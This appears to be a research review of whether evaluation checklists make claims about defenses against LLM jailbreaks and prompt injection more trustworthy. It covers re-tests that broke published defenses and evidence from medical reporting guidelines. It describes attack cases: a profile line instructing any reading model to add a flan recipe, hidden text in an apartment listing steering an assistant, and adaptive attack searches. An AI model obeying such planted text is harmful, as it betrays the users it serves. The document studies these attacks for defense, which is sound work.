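# Do Evaluation Checklists Make AI Safety Defense Claims More Trustworthy?

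## What is a defense claim, and what can a checklist do to it?

A large language model is a program that responds to text with text, and in many products it can now also browse the web, send email and edit files. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, and other people look for inputs that get around the training. A defense is a method meant to keep those people from making a model produce harmful output or take harmful actions. Researchers and companies have published many defenses with figures to show that they work, but many of those figures did not hold up when others tested the defenses harder. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past all 12 defenses they re-tested. One proposed remedy is a checklist of evaluation requirements that researchers would have to meet before calling a defense robust. Medical journals have used such lists for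 reports of clinical trials, machine learning conferences use them for submitted papers, and researchers who study attacks on image classifiers wrote one in 2019.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and defenses

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to do what its developer forbids. Suppose a company builds a homework tutor and forbids it to give away answers. A pupil jailbreaks the tutor by getting it to write a scene in which a teacher reads the answer key aloud.

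In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. A third party hides instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf, and the model follows them. Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, put a line in his LinkedIn profile telling any language model that read it to include a recipe for flan. NDTV reported that he then received a recruiter's message containing a job opportunity and the recipe. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a more harmful example, in which a landlord hides text in an apartment listing and an assistant recommends that apartment regardless of what its user asked for.

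One simple defense against prompt injection is called prompt sandwiching. The software repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the model reads the real task last. The recruiter's program would have told the model to write to the candidate about the job, shown it the profile, and then repeated the instruction. Other defenses train the model on examples of known attacks or use a second model to screen inputs and outputs.

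### What the figure leaves open

A typical claim is that a defense cuts the attack success rate from 60% to 1%. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made a claim of this type for its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. It generated 10,000 jailbreaking prompts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. The success rate was 86% without them and 4.4% with them, so the protected model refused over 95% of the attempts. In a later post, Anthropic restated the result as blocking 95% of the attacks that might otherwise have got through, which is a different quantity. The first figure is 100 minus 4.4, and the second is the 81.6-point drop divided by the original 86. They are close because the unprotected model was so easy to break. If the success rate had fallen from 10% to 4.4% instead, the first figure would still be over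 95%, but the second would be 56%.

The term "attack success rate" can mean either the share of attempts that get past a defense or the share of test cases in which at least one attempt does. The two can differ widely. In its July 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a test of prompt injection in coding tasks, with 40 scenarios and 200 attempts at each. With the model's extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, or about 45 out of 8,000, but those successes breached 13 of the 40 scenarios. Either figure alone would mislead a reader into thinking that the model is nearly immune or that it fails a third of the time. For another model in the same table, Claude Mythos 5, success per attempt fell from 0.45% to 0.41% when a filter was added, while the number of breached scenarios rose from 8 to 11.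 Differences that small may be noise, but whether the filter seems to have helped depends on which measure is used.

The number of attempts matters for the same reason. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan put an attacker's chance of success against that model at 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of ten would succeed 38% of the time, and at least one of a hundred 99% of the time. The measured rates rise more slowly, presumably because some scenarios fail after a few attempts and others almost never do. The hundred-attempt rate therefore has to be measured, because it can't be calculated from the one-attempt rate. VentureBeat compared what four developers disclosed about their spring 2026 models, and only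 Anthropic showed how attack success grows with repeated attempts.

How often attacks succeed also depends on the setting. VentureBeat, reporting on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, wrote that all 200 prompt injection attempts in a constrained coding environment failed. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

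A claim can be much more specific than "60% to 1%". *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on the successor to Anthropic's first system, reports that in over 1,700 hours of organized attempts to break the system, no attack drew out answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. An outsider can evaluate this claim because it states both the effort and the bar for success. The result also depends heavily on that bar, since an attack that extracted seven of the eight answers would not count.

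A bare percentage most often lacks a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker's knowledge alone makes a large difference. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can see the model's internal workings, those who see only its outputs and the numerical scores behind them, and those who see only the finished text. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker also knows how the defense works, because designs leak. A defender may keep a secret, such as a password, only if it is easy to replace and hard to extract. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), which contains the image-classifier checklist, adds that without a threat model a claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attack outside the stated threat model may be worth knowing about, but it does not break the claim.

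### Why robustness is harder to show than accuracy

Accuracy is an average. To learn how often a classifier names the right animal, a researcher draws a thousand pictures at random and counts; nineteen times in twenty the result will lie within about three percentage points of the truth. Robustness is a statement about the worst case. Write *f* for the model, *x* for an input, *y* for the correct answer and *L* for the penalty on a wrong one. The ordinary error is the average of *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) over inputs. One common measure of robustness, as Carlini and colleagues define it, puts a maximum inside the average:

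$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\,:\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

The attacker may replace *x* with any *x′* that differs from it by less than a set amount ε, and the defense is judged on the worst replacement. Random sampling can estimate how a defense performs on average, but it doesn't establish the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an adversary who searches for it may find it.

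Any particular attack therefore gives only a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve. A successful attack within the threat model shows that the defense is not robust, but a failed one could mean either that the defense is strong or that the attack is weak. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defense robust, and that evaluators can at most try hard to break it and fail. The developer Simon Willison (2026) made the same point about a system that had withstood 6,000 prompt injection attempts, which he said were no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. Those attempts would put the success rate below about 0.05% only if they were a random sample of everything attackers will ever try, which they are not.

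An attack test checks that an attack can find a known weakness before testers count the attack's failure against a defense as evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues suggest running the attack on a deliberately broken model, or on a defense that others have already broken, to confirm that it succeeds. The test catches attacks that fail because of a programming error, which they say happens very often, but it cannot show that no better attack exists.

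The weakest common evidence is the static test, which evaluates a defense against a fixed set of attacks collected beforehand. An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defense under test. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured the difference on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by comparing the most successful static attack on each of several defenses with the most successful adaptive one. The average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On a second model the gap was 11.5 points, so its size depends a good deal on what is tested.

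An attack described as adaptive is not necessarily strong. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates prompt injections tailored to the defense, restored attack success against most defenses that had suppressed the static attack, but in a few cases its attacks did worse than the static one. In the coding test of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic calls its threat model deliberately permissive because the attacker practices on the same scenarios used in the test and gets many attempts at each. However, the attack tool had practiced on earlier models before Anthropic transferred it to Opus 5, which makes the test less generous to the attacker in that respect.

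These problems are worse for language models than for image classifiers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that image researchers could agree on a narrow problem, such as whether changing each pixel by at most 8/255 flips the label. An attack on a language model may be any text at all, so the ε in the formula above no longer applies. Someone must also judge whether the output is harmful. Researchers usually leave that to another language model, which makes mistakes and which attackers can also fool. If a defense used the same judge internally and blocked whatever the judge flagged, it would score perfectly by definition. A model that refuses every request would also score perfectly, so a safety figure means little without a usefulness figure.

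An overclaim is a robustness claim stronger than a competent independent test supports. It can be honest, because people who have spent months building a defense are badly placed to notice that their own attacks on it were weak. It can also come from how a result is worded. If a defense blocks 99% of the attacks in a collection, a paper can accurately report that figure but may overclaim if it calls the defense "robust to prompt injection".

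### Three instruments

"Checklist" covers several different things, and the example of a team that has tested its defense only against a static set shows how they differ.

A reporting guideline, such as CONSORT for randomized medical trials, lists what a study report must contain. The team can comply with such a guideline by stating plainly which fixed attacks it ran, without running any others.

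An author checklist is a form on which authors declare what their paper contains when they submit it. For example, a team might answer "no" to a question about adaptive attacks and perhaps give a reason. The answers are self-reported, and the consequences of a "no" depend on the conference.

An evaluation prerequisite is a test or disclosure required before a paper may claim robustness. The team has to attack its own defense or drop the claim. This is the most demanding of the three, and enforcing it requires someone who can withhold something, usually publication. Many researchers already endorse the idea as a norm. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which breaks and rebuilds a jailbreak defense, calls adaptive evaluation "a prerequisite for credible LLM-safety claims", and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, says in its guide to attacks on machine learning that researchers who propose a mitigation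 should also try to break it. Without someone to enforce it, though, the norm is only advice. The 2019 checklist was also advice, and Carlini and colleagues warned readers against using it to decide whether an evaluation was sufficient.

### From the form to a true claim

For a checklist to make defense claims more trustworthy, four things have to happen:

1. Authors answer the form truthfully.
2. The paper reports more.
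3. The authors do the evaluation better.
4. The claim is more often true.

Evidence for one link is not evidence for the next. A team can truthfully tick the box for an adaptive attack but leave the details out of the paper. Even if the paper describes the attack fully, the attack may be a poor one. A thorough evaluation can still miss a weakness that a more skilled attacker finds later. The last link can also hold without the third. If authors narrow the claim to what they tested, it becomes true without a new experiment, which helps readers but doesn't improve the defense.

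Some links are also harder to study than others. Anyone with patience can compare forms with papers, or count how many papers report an item before and after a rule came in. Judging whether an evaluation was good takes an expert, and finding out whether the claim was true takes an expert who attacks the defense. A good deal of favorable evidence for a requirement can therefore accumulate on the first two links while nobody has studied the fourth.

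### Two expectations

People who favor requirements expect them to improve the weakest evaluations. Many bad evaluations repeat familiar mistakes, and Carlini and colleagues put each item on their list because they knew of several broken evaluations in which following it would have revealed the flaw. A written requirement also helps reviewers. Even a reviewer who could never devise an attack on a new defense can ask for the adaptive attack, and can point to a rule when the authors object. Some teams that are required to attack their own defense will break it before they publish.

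The opposite expectation is that authors will tick boxes, meeting the requirement in form without doing the work it was meant to secure. They might run a standard attack with a small computing budget and label it adaptive. Readers would then be worse off than before, because the paper would look more rigorous than it is. The researchers who wrote the 2019 checklist shared some of this worry. They called its items "neither necessary nor sufficient", thought that some completely ineffective defenses probably satisfied all of them, and noted that some of the strongest defenses of the day did not. They wrote that following the list blindly would likely be counterproductive. Nasr and colleagues similarly warn against treating their attacks as a target for defenses to meet.

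Both sides can accept that authors will disclose more once a form requires it. They disagree about the third link, which is whether an author who has to report an attack will try harder to make it succeed. The answer may well differ between a team that never thought of testing adaptively and a team that would rather not know the result.

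## How far do published LLM defenses fall short of their claims?

Nasr and colleagues, fourteen researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, released their re-test in October 2025 and published it at USENIX Security, a leading security conference, in 2026. They chose the 12 defenses to cover a wide range of techniques. Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and RPO rely on the wording of the prompt. Spotlighting marks off the text the model should trust, and RPO adds a prompt tuned against known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate classifiers that screen text. Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check and rely on the attacker not knowing about it.

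### Claimed and re-measured rates

Most of the 12 defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but most let through over 90% of attacks when Nasr and colleagues re-tested them. The MetaSecAlign paper reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant with tools such as Slack and a travel booking service reads text containing planted instructions. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% on a subset of that benchmark. The Data Sentinel paper reported that its defense missed almost no attacks, but Nasr's team got past it every time. They also succeeded in every case they tried against StruQ. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, they reached 100% against Circuit Breakers and 98% against RPO. MELON let through 76% of attacks when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

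The AgentDojo figures give the percentage of test cases broken, and a case counts as broken if any of up to 800 tries succeeds. A fixed attack gets one try per case, so the increase from 2% to 96% comes partly from the extra tries and partly from the attacker learning from earlier ones.

Nasr and colleagues warn that their numbers are not necessarily comparable across defenses. They followed each defense's original procedure, so they tested some on harmful requests and others on planted instructions. They say their aim was to show that current evaluations mislead. Results can be compared directly only where the benchmark and the model are the same, so the table gives their AgentDojo results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

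| Defense | Cases broken by a fixed attack | Cases broken by adaptive search | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
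| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The median excludes cases where the search never broke the defense, and the Protect AI row excludes some tasks that its filter made impossible to attack. Even so, MELON and PIGuard look perfect against the fixed attack but fail in most cases against the search.

The choice of model matters as much as the defense. Nasr and colleagues mention attack success rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting against static attacks, but that figure is for Spotlighting combined with MetaSecAlign's model, which let through only 5% of attacks with no extra defense. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack failed in every case even with no defense, while the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases. Anyone who tested a useless defense on GPT-5 Mini with that static attack would have measured a 0% success rate and might have published the result. Running the same attack on the undefended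 model would have shown that the defense wasn't responsible.

### The contest

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with over 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. At least one person broke each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted. The search broke 69% of them, and the most successful participant who tried all 29 broke 75%.

The 100% figure means that at least one contestant, out of possibly several hundred, broke each scenario. Success per submission was much lower. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended thinking, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% with MELON, so MELON made attacks much harder for the typical contestant. Results for the other defenses were mixed. On Grok 4, Spotlighting cut the rate from 10.9% to 2.7%, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3% without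 it. The filter is unlikely to have helped attackers, so the rates probably reflect who took part and how often they resubmitted. Nasr and colleagues caution that contestants ranged from experts to people who spammed the form. For someone defending against a determined attacker, the 100% figure is the relevant one.

### Other re-tests

The result was not surprising. Six months earlier, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had tested eight such defenses and bypassed all of them, with attack success rates consistently above 50%.

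Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much a short test misses. They set Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against one another in 21 scenarios, in which the defender might have to keep a password secret or resist a forged review score. The attacker remembered earlier rounds, but the defender met each message as a new conversation. If only the first round counts, attackers won between 0% and 1% of the 945 battles, depending on the defending model. Within 15 rounds they won 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the success rate was still rising when the battles stopped. (The abstract that Jain and colleagues published with ICML, a leading machine learning conference, gives a slightly different range of 8.3% to 19.0%.)

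In a side experiment on three of the scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 battles, while one with the same 15 tries but no memory of them won none. A defense paper that repeats its fixed attacks more often may therefore still report an attack success rate near zero. Jain and colleagues tested models without published defenses, so their study shows how far a one-round test can mislead, but it doesn't show that any particular defense paper's results were misleading.

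### Why the original figures were so low

The simplest reason defenses fall short of their claims is that they are tested on reused attacks. Many designers train or tune a defense on known attacks and then test it on similar ones. In *AutoDojo*, PIGuard blocked every static attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of adapted ones, and Protect AI's detector let through 7.2% of static attacks and 15.4% of adapted ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports the same pattern for PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, with up to 50.0% of adaptive attacks succeeding. A checklist can catch this problem fairly easily, because a reviewer can usually see from a paper whether its attacks came from an existing collection.

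Nasr and colleagues report that researchers who go beyond a fixed set often run a published attack algorithm unchanged. A checklist can require researchers to state whether they adapted the attack to their defense, but it is much less able to show whether they adapted it well. JBShield's designers modified an attack to target their own detector and reported that it succeeded 0% of the time in some settings. *Revisiting JBShield* used a better modification and reported an average success rate of 46.2% across five configurations, with 53.4% in the strongest. Data Sentinel's designers had also run adaptive attacks. Both teams could truthfully have answered yes on the checklist, as could the designers of the thirteen image-classifier defenses that a 2020 re-test broke.

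*RAISED* (2026), which presents a prompt injection defense, is more careful on this point. It claims robustness only to attacks written without reference to the defended model. It also reports tests with an adaptive attack tool, but in most configurations the tool never produced a successful attack it could learn from. The paper does not count these runs in the defense's favor, since "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness." A checklist that required adaptive testing might have led a less careful team to report the same runs as a 0% attack success rate.

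Small attack budgets also produce low success rates, because success rates climb with repeated attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured this effect without using a jailbreak. When they gave the small model Llama 2 50 harmful requests in plain words, a judge based on another language model counted none of the answers as harmful. When they repeated each request 100 times, half of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Common benchmarks do little about this, because they standardize the requests and the judges but often leave each attack with its original search settings, according to *Fair ASR* (2026). A checklist could make authors state how many attempts they allowed, but making them allow more would cost money.

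The remaining cause is how papers judge whether an attack succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues measured a 96.0% success rate for attacks in low-resource languages when they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. Reading the answers explained much of the gap, because 31 of the 50 from one model only translated the request back into English.

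Judge errors can make a defense look weaker or stronger than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found them only slightly better than chance on average, with errors that often exaggerated the attacker's success. However, people labeled only answers that another automated judge had flagged, so the study could detect false alarms but not the harmful answers that this judge missed. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the output increased the rate at which a judge passed harmful answers as safe by up to 24 percentage points. False alarms can also make a defense look better if they inflate the attack success rate without the defense, which a paper uses as the baseline for measuring improvement.

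Some of the published failures could in principle be false alarms of this type, but Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand. Such false alarms are unlikely in AgentDojo, because software checks whether the assistant carried out the planted task. For jailbreak papers, a checklist could require authors to compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with human ones, which is tedious but takes no skill at attacking models.

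### How common the faults are

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for nine pitfalls. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the instances.

Evertz and colleagues found that the most common pitfall, present in 53 of the 72 papers, was failing to say exactly which model the researchers had used. None of the 53 mentioned the omission. The model version can change a robustness figure considerably. When Evertz and colleagues ran the same 16 types of attack on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one leaked its secret in 4.6% of attempts and the other in 16.1%. They also found that 34 papers overgeneralized from the models tested to others, and that 15 used, or probably used, unvalidated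 labels from a language model. Nine of those 15 discussed the problem, so researchers already seem to know that language model judges can be unreliable.

These counts don't estimate how many defense claims are false. Only about half of the papers study the security of language models; the rest use the models for tasks such as finding bugs. Nasr and colleagues consider the lack of an adaptive attack the central fault, but it is not among the nine pitfalls. A checklist built from this audit would fix how most papers report the model's version but could leave the robustness claims unchanged.

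Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) base their argument in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* on examples and their own experiments, not on a count of papers. They cite evaluations that used as few as 40, 50, 100 or 159 harmful requests. They calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. By the same method, a defense that stops every attack on 50 requests could still have a true failure rate of 7% on similar requests. That range applies only to the attack the researchers ran, and a better attack might succeed more often.

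They also ran one standard attack on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, varying small details of the setup that a careful researcher might choose without thinking. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and dropped to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. A mistake in handling a single invisible space character cut the same attack's success against another model by 28%. Bugs like this matter more for defense papers than for attack papers, because researchers have less reason to look for a bug when their new defense succeeds than when their new attack fails.

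### Objections to the re-tests

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. A company choosing a defense may care a great deal about that difficulty. Their results partly address this concern, since the search needed a median of only 13 to 46 tries on Gemini 2.5 Pro in the cases where it succeeded. *AutoDojo* used a more limited attacker, which revised its injection six times and didn't know which defense it faced. It got 28.0% of injections past PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini but only 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so against a modest attacker the same defense can look poor on one model and decent on another.

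A defense that falls short of a claim of near-zero attack success may still be worth having if it makes attacks harder. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the attacker's median number of tries from 13 to 46 and kept 29% of cases unbroken. But it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed from 74% to 39%, which few users would accept. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the share of broken cases from 75% to 47% with no loss of ordinary performance. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger attack budget would break the remaining cases too, but they did not test this. They also accept that detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks.

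The choice of defenses is a more serious limit. The re-testers did not choose the 12 at random, so "12 out of 12" cannot be used to estimate what share of all published defenses would fail. They do not seem to have targeted rivals, since one of them had co-written StruQ and another had written up prompt sandwiching. But they left out defenses that plan the assistant's actions before it reads any untrusted text, such as CaMeL, which five of the fourteen re-testers helped design. They explain that in most of their scenarios the attack would be guaranteed to fail, because the planted text cannot influence the plan. They add that such defenses suit a limited set of tasks and make the assistant noticeably less useful. The reason is sound, but the best-known evidence against published defenses therefore omits the type most likely to withstand attack.

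### Defenses that held

In 2026, independent researchers tested two defenses of that type, CaMeL and Progent, both from 2025. Neither needs to recognize an attack. CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and limits what the assistant may do with it, and Progent checks every action against a set of rules.

*AutoDojo* rated CaMeL the most effective overall of the ten defenses it tested. Its adapted attacks succeeded in 7.7% of cases against Progent on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 52.4% without a defense. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Attack success averaged 25.8% without Progent. With Progent, it averaged 4.2% under static attacks and 2.6% under an adaptive attack they wrote for it. They call this a single small data point because they used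 one handmade attack template on a weak model, and they leave a stronger automated attack for later work. The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the static ones, so the low rate may reflect a weak attack as well as an effective defense.

*AutoDojo* found that Progent reduced ordinary task completion by at most 7 percentage points, while CaMeL caused the largest loss on four of the five models. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) used new injection cases that were not adapted to each defense, and found that CaMeL cut attack success from 17.5% to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of tasks. CaMeL's designers had reported 77% task completion on AgentDojo, compared with 84% with no defense. The 27.5% and 77% figures come from different tasks, so they do not contradict each other, but they suggest that an outsider should re-test a defense's usefulness as well as its security.

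Simple protection can work for the narrower job of keeping a model from revealing secrets. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. Ordinary program code that checked each reply before it reached the user leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter helps only when the developer can specify in advance what must not get out, which is rarely possible for harmful advice.

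Two defenses from 2026 also did well in adaptive tests, but neither test was independent. ROPE, which like CaMeL tracks the origin of data, held up in *AutoDojo*, but four of the benchmark's six authors helped design ROPE. RTV, the jailbreak detector that *Revisiting JBShield* proposes as a replacement, let through at most 7% of attacks by an attacker who knew exactly how it worked, at 13 times the computation. RTV's designers ran that test, just as JBShield's designers produced the 0% figure for JBShield.

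## Did reporting standards make medical trials better reported?

Medical journals have used a checklist since 1996 to get researchers to report trials more fully. Many studies have measured the results, mostly by looking at whether papers report more once journals ask for specific details.

In a randomized trial, researchers assign patients to groups by chance, give each group a different treatment and compare how they fare. Chance makes the groups alike on average, so the treatment is the most likely reason for any large difference between them. This works only if nobody can steer particular patients into particular groups. If a doctor enrolling patients knows that the next one will get the new drug, the doctor might hold back a very sick patient until a placebo slot comes up, which would make the drug look better than it is. Allocation concealment prevents this by hiding the next assignment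 from whoever enrolls patients, for example in sealed containers numbered in order. Blinding is a separate precaution that hides the treatment after assignment. Readers can't tell from a trial's results whether the researchers concealed the allocation, so they depend on the paper to report it.

### CONSORT

*Consolidated standards of reporting trials (CONSORT) and the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) traces CONSORT to the mid-1990s, when a group of trial researchers, statisticians, epidemiologists and journal editors set out to close such gaps. The first version, from 1996, had a 21-item checklist and a flow diagram that tracks participants through the trial. The 2001 revision had 22 items and took account of new evidence that trials which leave out certain details tend to give biased estimates of how well a treatment works. The 2010 revision had 25 items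 and split some that had combined several demands into sub-items. The latest update came out in 2025, too late for the evaluations below to test it.

CONSORT asks only for disclosure, so a trial that did not conceal the allocation can comply by saying so.

Journals can endorse, request or enforce CONSORT, but researchers often blur these distinctions. A journal endorses CONSORT by recommending it in an editorial or in its instructions to authors. It requests the checklist if authors have to submit a completed copy with their manuscript. It enforces CONSORT only if someone compares the completed checklist with the manuscript and asks for whatever is missing. Turner and colleagues count both a recommendation and a compulsory checklist as endorsement. Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, say that a journal "actively implements"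 CONSORT if it requires a completed checklist, whether or not anyone reads it.

Journals apply even the weaker steps inconsistently. Over 600 journals had endorsed CONSORT by 2012, but a survey cited by Turner and colleagues found that only 38% of 165 journals mentioned it in their instructions. *BMJ Open* requires the CONSORT form for every trial, but in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) screened its submissions and found that 4 of the 28 trials that had passed the first editorial cut had come without one.

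### Journals that endorse and journals that don't

The review by Turner and colleagues gathered 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. It tracked 27 outcomes: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four more detailed questions about blinding, and a total score. Its two main comparisons were between trials in endorsing and non-endorsing journals, and between trials published before and after a journal endorsed the checklist.

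In the first comparison, 25 of the 27 outcomes favored the endorsing journals, and five of those passed a strict statistical test. The outcomes come from overlapping sets of trials, so the 25 results are weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent. Allocation concealment showed the largest effect, with 45% of trials in endorsing journals describing it adequately, compared with 22% elsewhere. The pooled relative risk was 1.81, meaning that trials in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe it adequately, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.25 to 2.61. (This is slightly lower than 45 divided by 22 because the review averaged the ratios found within each evaluation.) The relative risk was 1.61 for explaining how the researchers chose the sample size and 1.59 for explaining how they generated the random sequence. It was only 1.07 for explaining the trial's background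 and exactly 1 for describing the treatments.

The before-and-after comparison uses fewer evaluations, typically three per outcome. Seven outcomes, not including allocation concealment, clearly improved after endorsement. The share of trials that fully reported how many participants they had analyzed, for example, rose from 38% to 76%. Reporting of one aspect of blinding clearly worsened, falling to about a quarter of its earlier rate in a single evaluation of 75 trials. Turner and colleagues overlook this result when they conclude that nothing suggests endorsement makes reporting worse, although a single small evaluation is weak evidence of harm.

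Neither comparison shows that endorsement caused the improvement. Journals choose whether to endorse CONSORT. A journal with a statistics editor and many submissions is probably more likely to endorse it, and would probably publish better-reported trials anyway. Comparing a journal with its own past avoids that problem, but trial reports may have been improving everywhere, and journals adopted other reforms, such as trial registration, in the same period. Only 4 of the 53 publications in the review reported adjusting for any such factor, and none of the evaluations was a randomized experiment.

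Turner and colleagues argue that their figures probably understate what CONSORT can do. Many journals that endorsed CONSORT did little to enforce it, and some authors publishing in other journals used the checklist unprompted. Both would shrink the measured gap between endorsing and non-endorsing journals, but differences in journal quality could widen it, and nobody knows which effect is larger. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (2012), a shorter version of the review, discloses that three of its five authors lead the group that writes CONSORT. The review nonetheless shows that much is still missing from trial reports. In its largest sample, under 18% of trial reports published after CONSORT appeared explained how the random sequence was generated, compared with under 9% before.

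The evidence for other guidelines is even weaker. A 2014 review of nine of them by Stevens and colleagues was inconclusive about whether endorsement helps, according to *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* (2024). Mondal, Varikasuvu and Sarangi write in *Inadequate Reporting in Randomized Trials* (2025) that people who pool trial results still often find that reports omit allocation concealment or describe it vaguely. When these people email the researchers, they often get no reply. Any replies stay in private inboxes, so the next team has to ask again. Mondal and colleagues also cite a survey of specialist dentists in which 17.5% recognized CONSORT and 7% had ever used a reporting guideline.

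### Requests that nobody checks

A journal can test the effect of a requirement by randomly assigning manuscripts to different handling, as a trial assigns patients to different treatments. The largest such experiment tested a compulsory checklist with no further enforcement. The checklist was for ARRIVE, a 2010 guideline that does for animal experiments roughly what CONSORT does for trials. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, randomized 1,689 animal studies submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* in 2015. Authors in one group received an email saying that review could not proceed until they returned a completed checklist, with the manuscript page that covered each item. The other group's manuscripts were handled as usual.

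The requirement was less strict than the email suggested. If a form was missing, the journal's staff followed up once and then let the paper proceed, and nobody compared any form with its manuscript. Authors, academic editors and peer reviewers did not know an experiment was under way.

Trained assessors, unaware of which group a paper belonged to, scored the 672 accepted papers on 38 points. No paper met all of them. The median paper met 36.8% of the points that applied to it without the request and 39.5% with it. Only one point clearly improved, the description of the animals' living conditions (lighting, temperature, food and so on), which 52.1% of papers met without the request and 74.1% met with it. In the request group, 301 of the 332 papers came with a completed form, so most authors had filled in a form about items that were largely missing from their papers. The request also added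 about three days to the median time a paper spent in the editorial office.

Hair and colleagues conclude that a "mandatory" form without checks has little or no impact, which may be slightly too strong. In the request group, 41.5% of papers reported whether the researchers had assigned animals at random, compared with 29.1% in the other group. By the usual formula, the 95% interval for that difference is about 5 to 20 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although this was one of several unplanned comparisons. Reporting of blinded assessment was nearly the same in both groups (19.2% against 18.8%).

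The experiment also found that two trained assessors agreed on some checklist items no more often than they would by chance. One such item was whether a paper stated the unit of analysis for at least one statistical test. An editor could hardly enforce an item like that. Hair and colleagues recommend shorter checklists with items that assessors can agree on.

A smaller audit found apparent box-ticking. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* (2023) examined 250 animal studies from 2018, 18 of which included a statement of compliance with ARRIVE. None of the 18 came close to complying. Three of the papers included a completed checklist, but the checklists did not match the papers. Some listed the animals' health and welfare as "not relevant".

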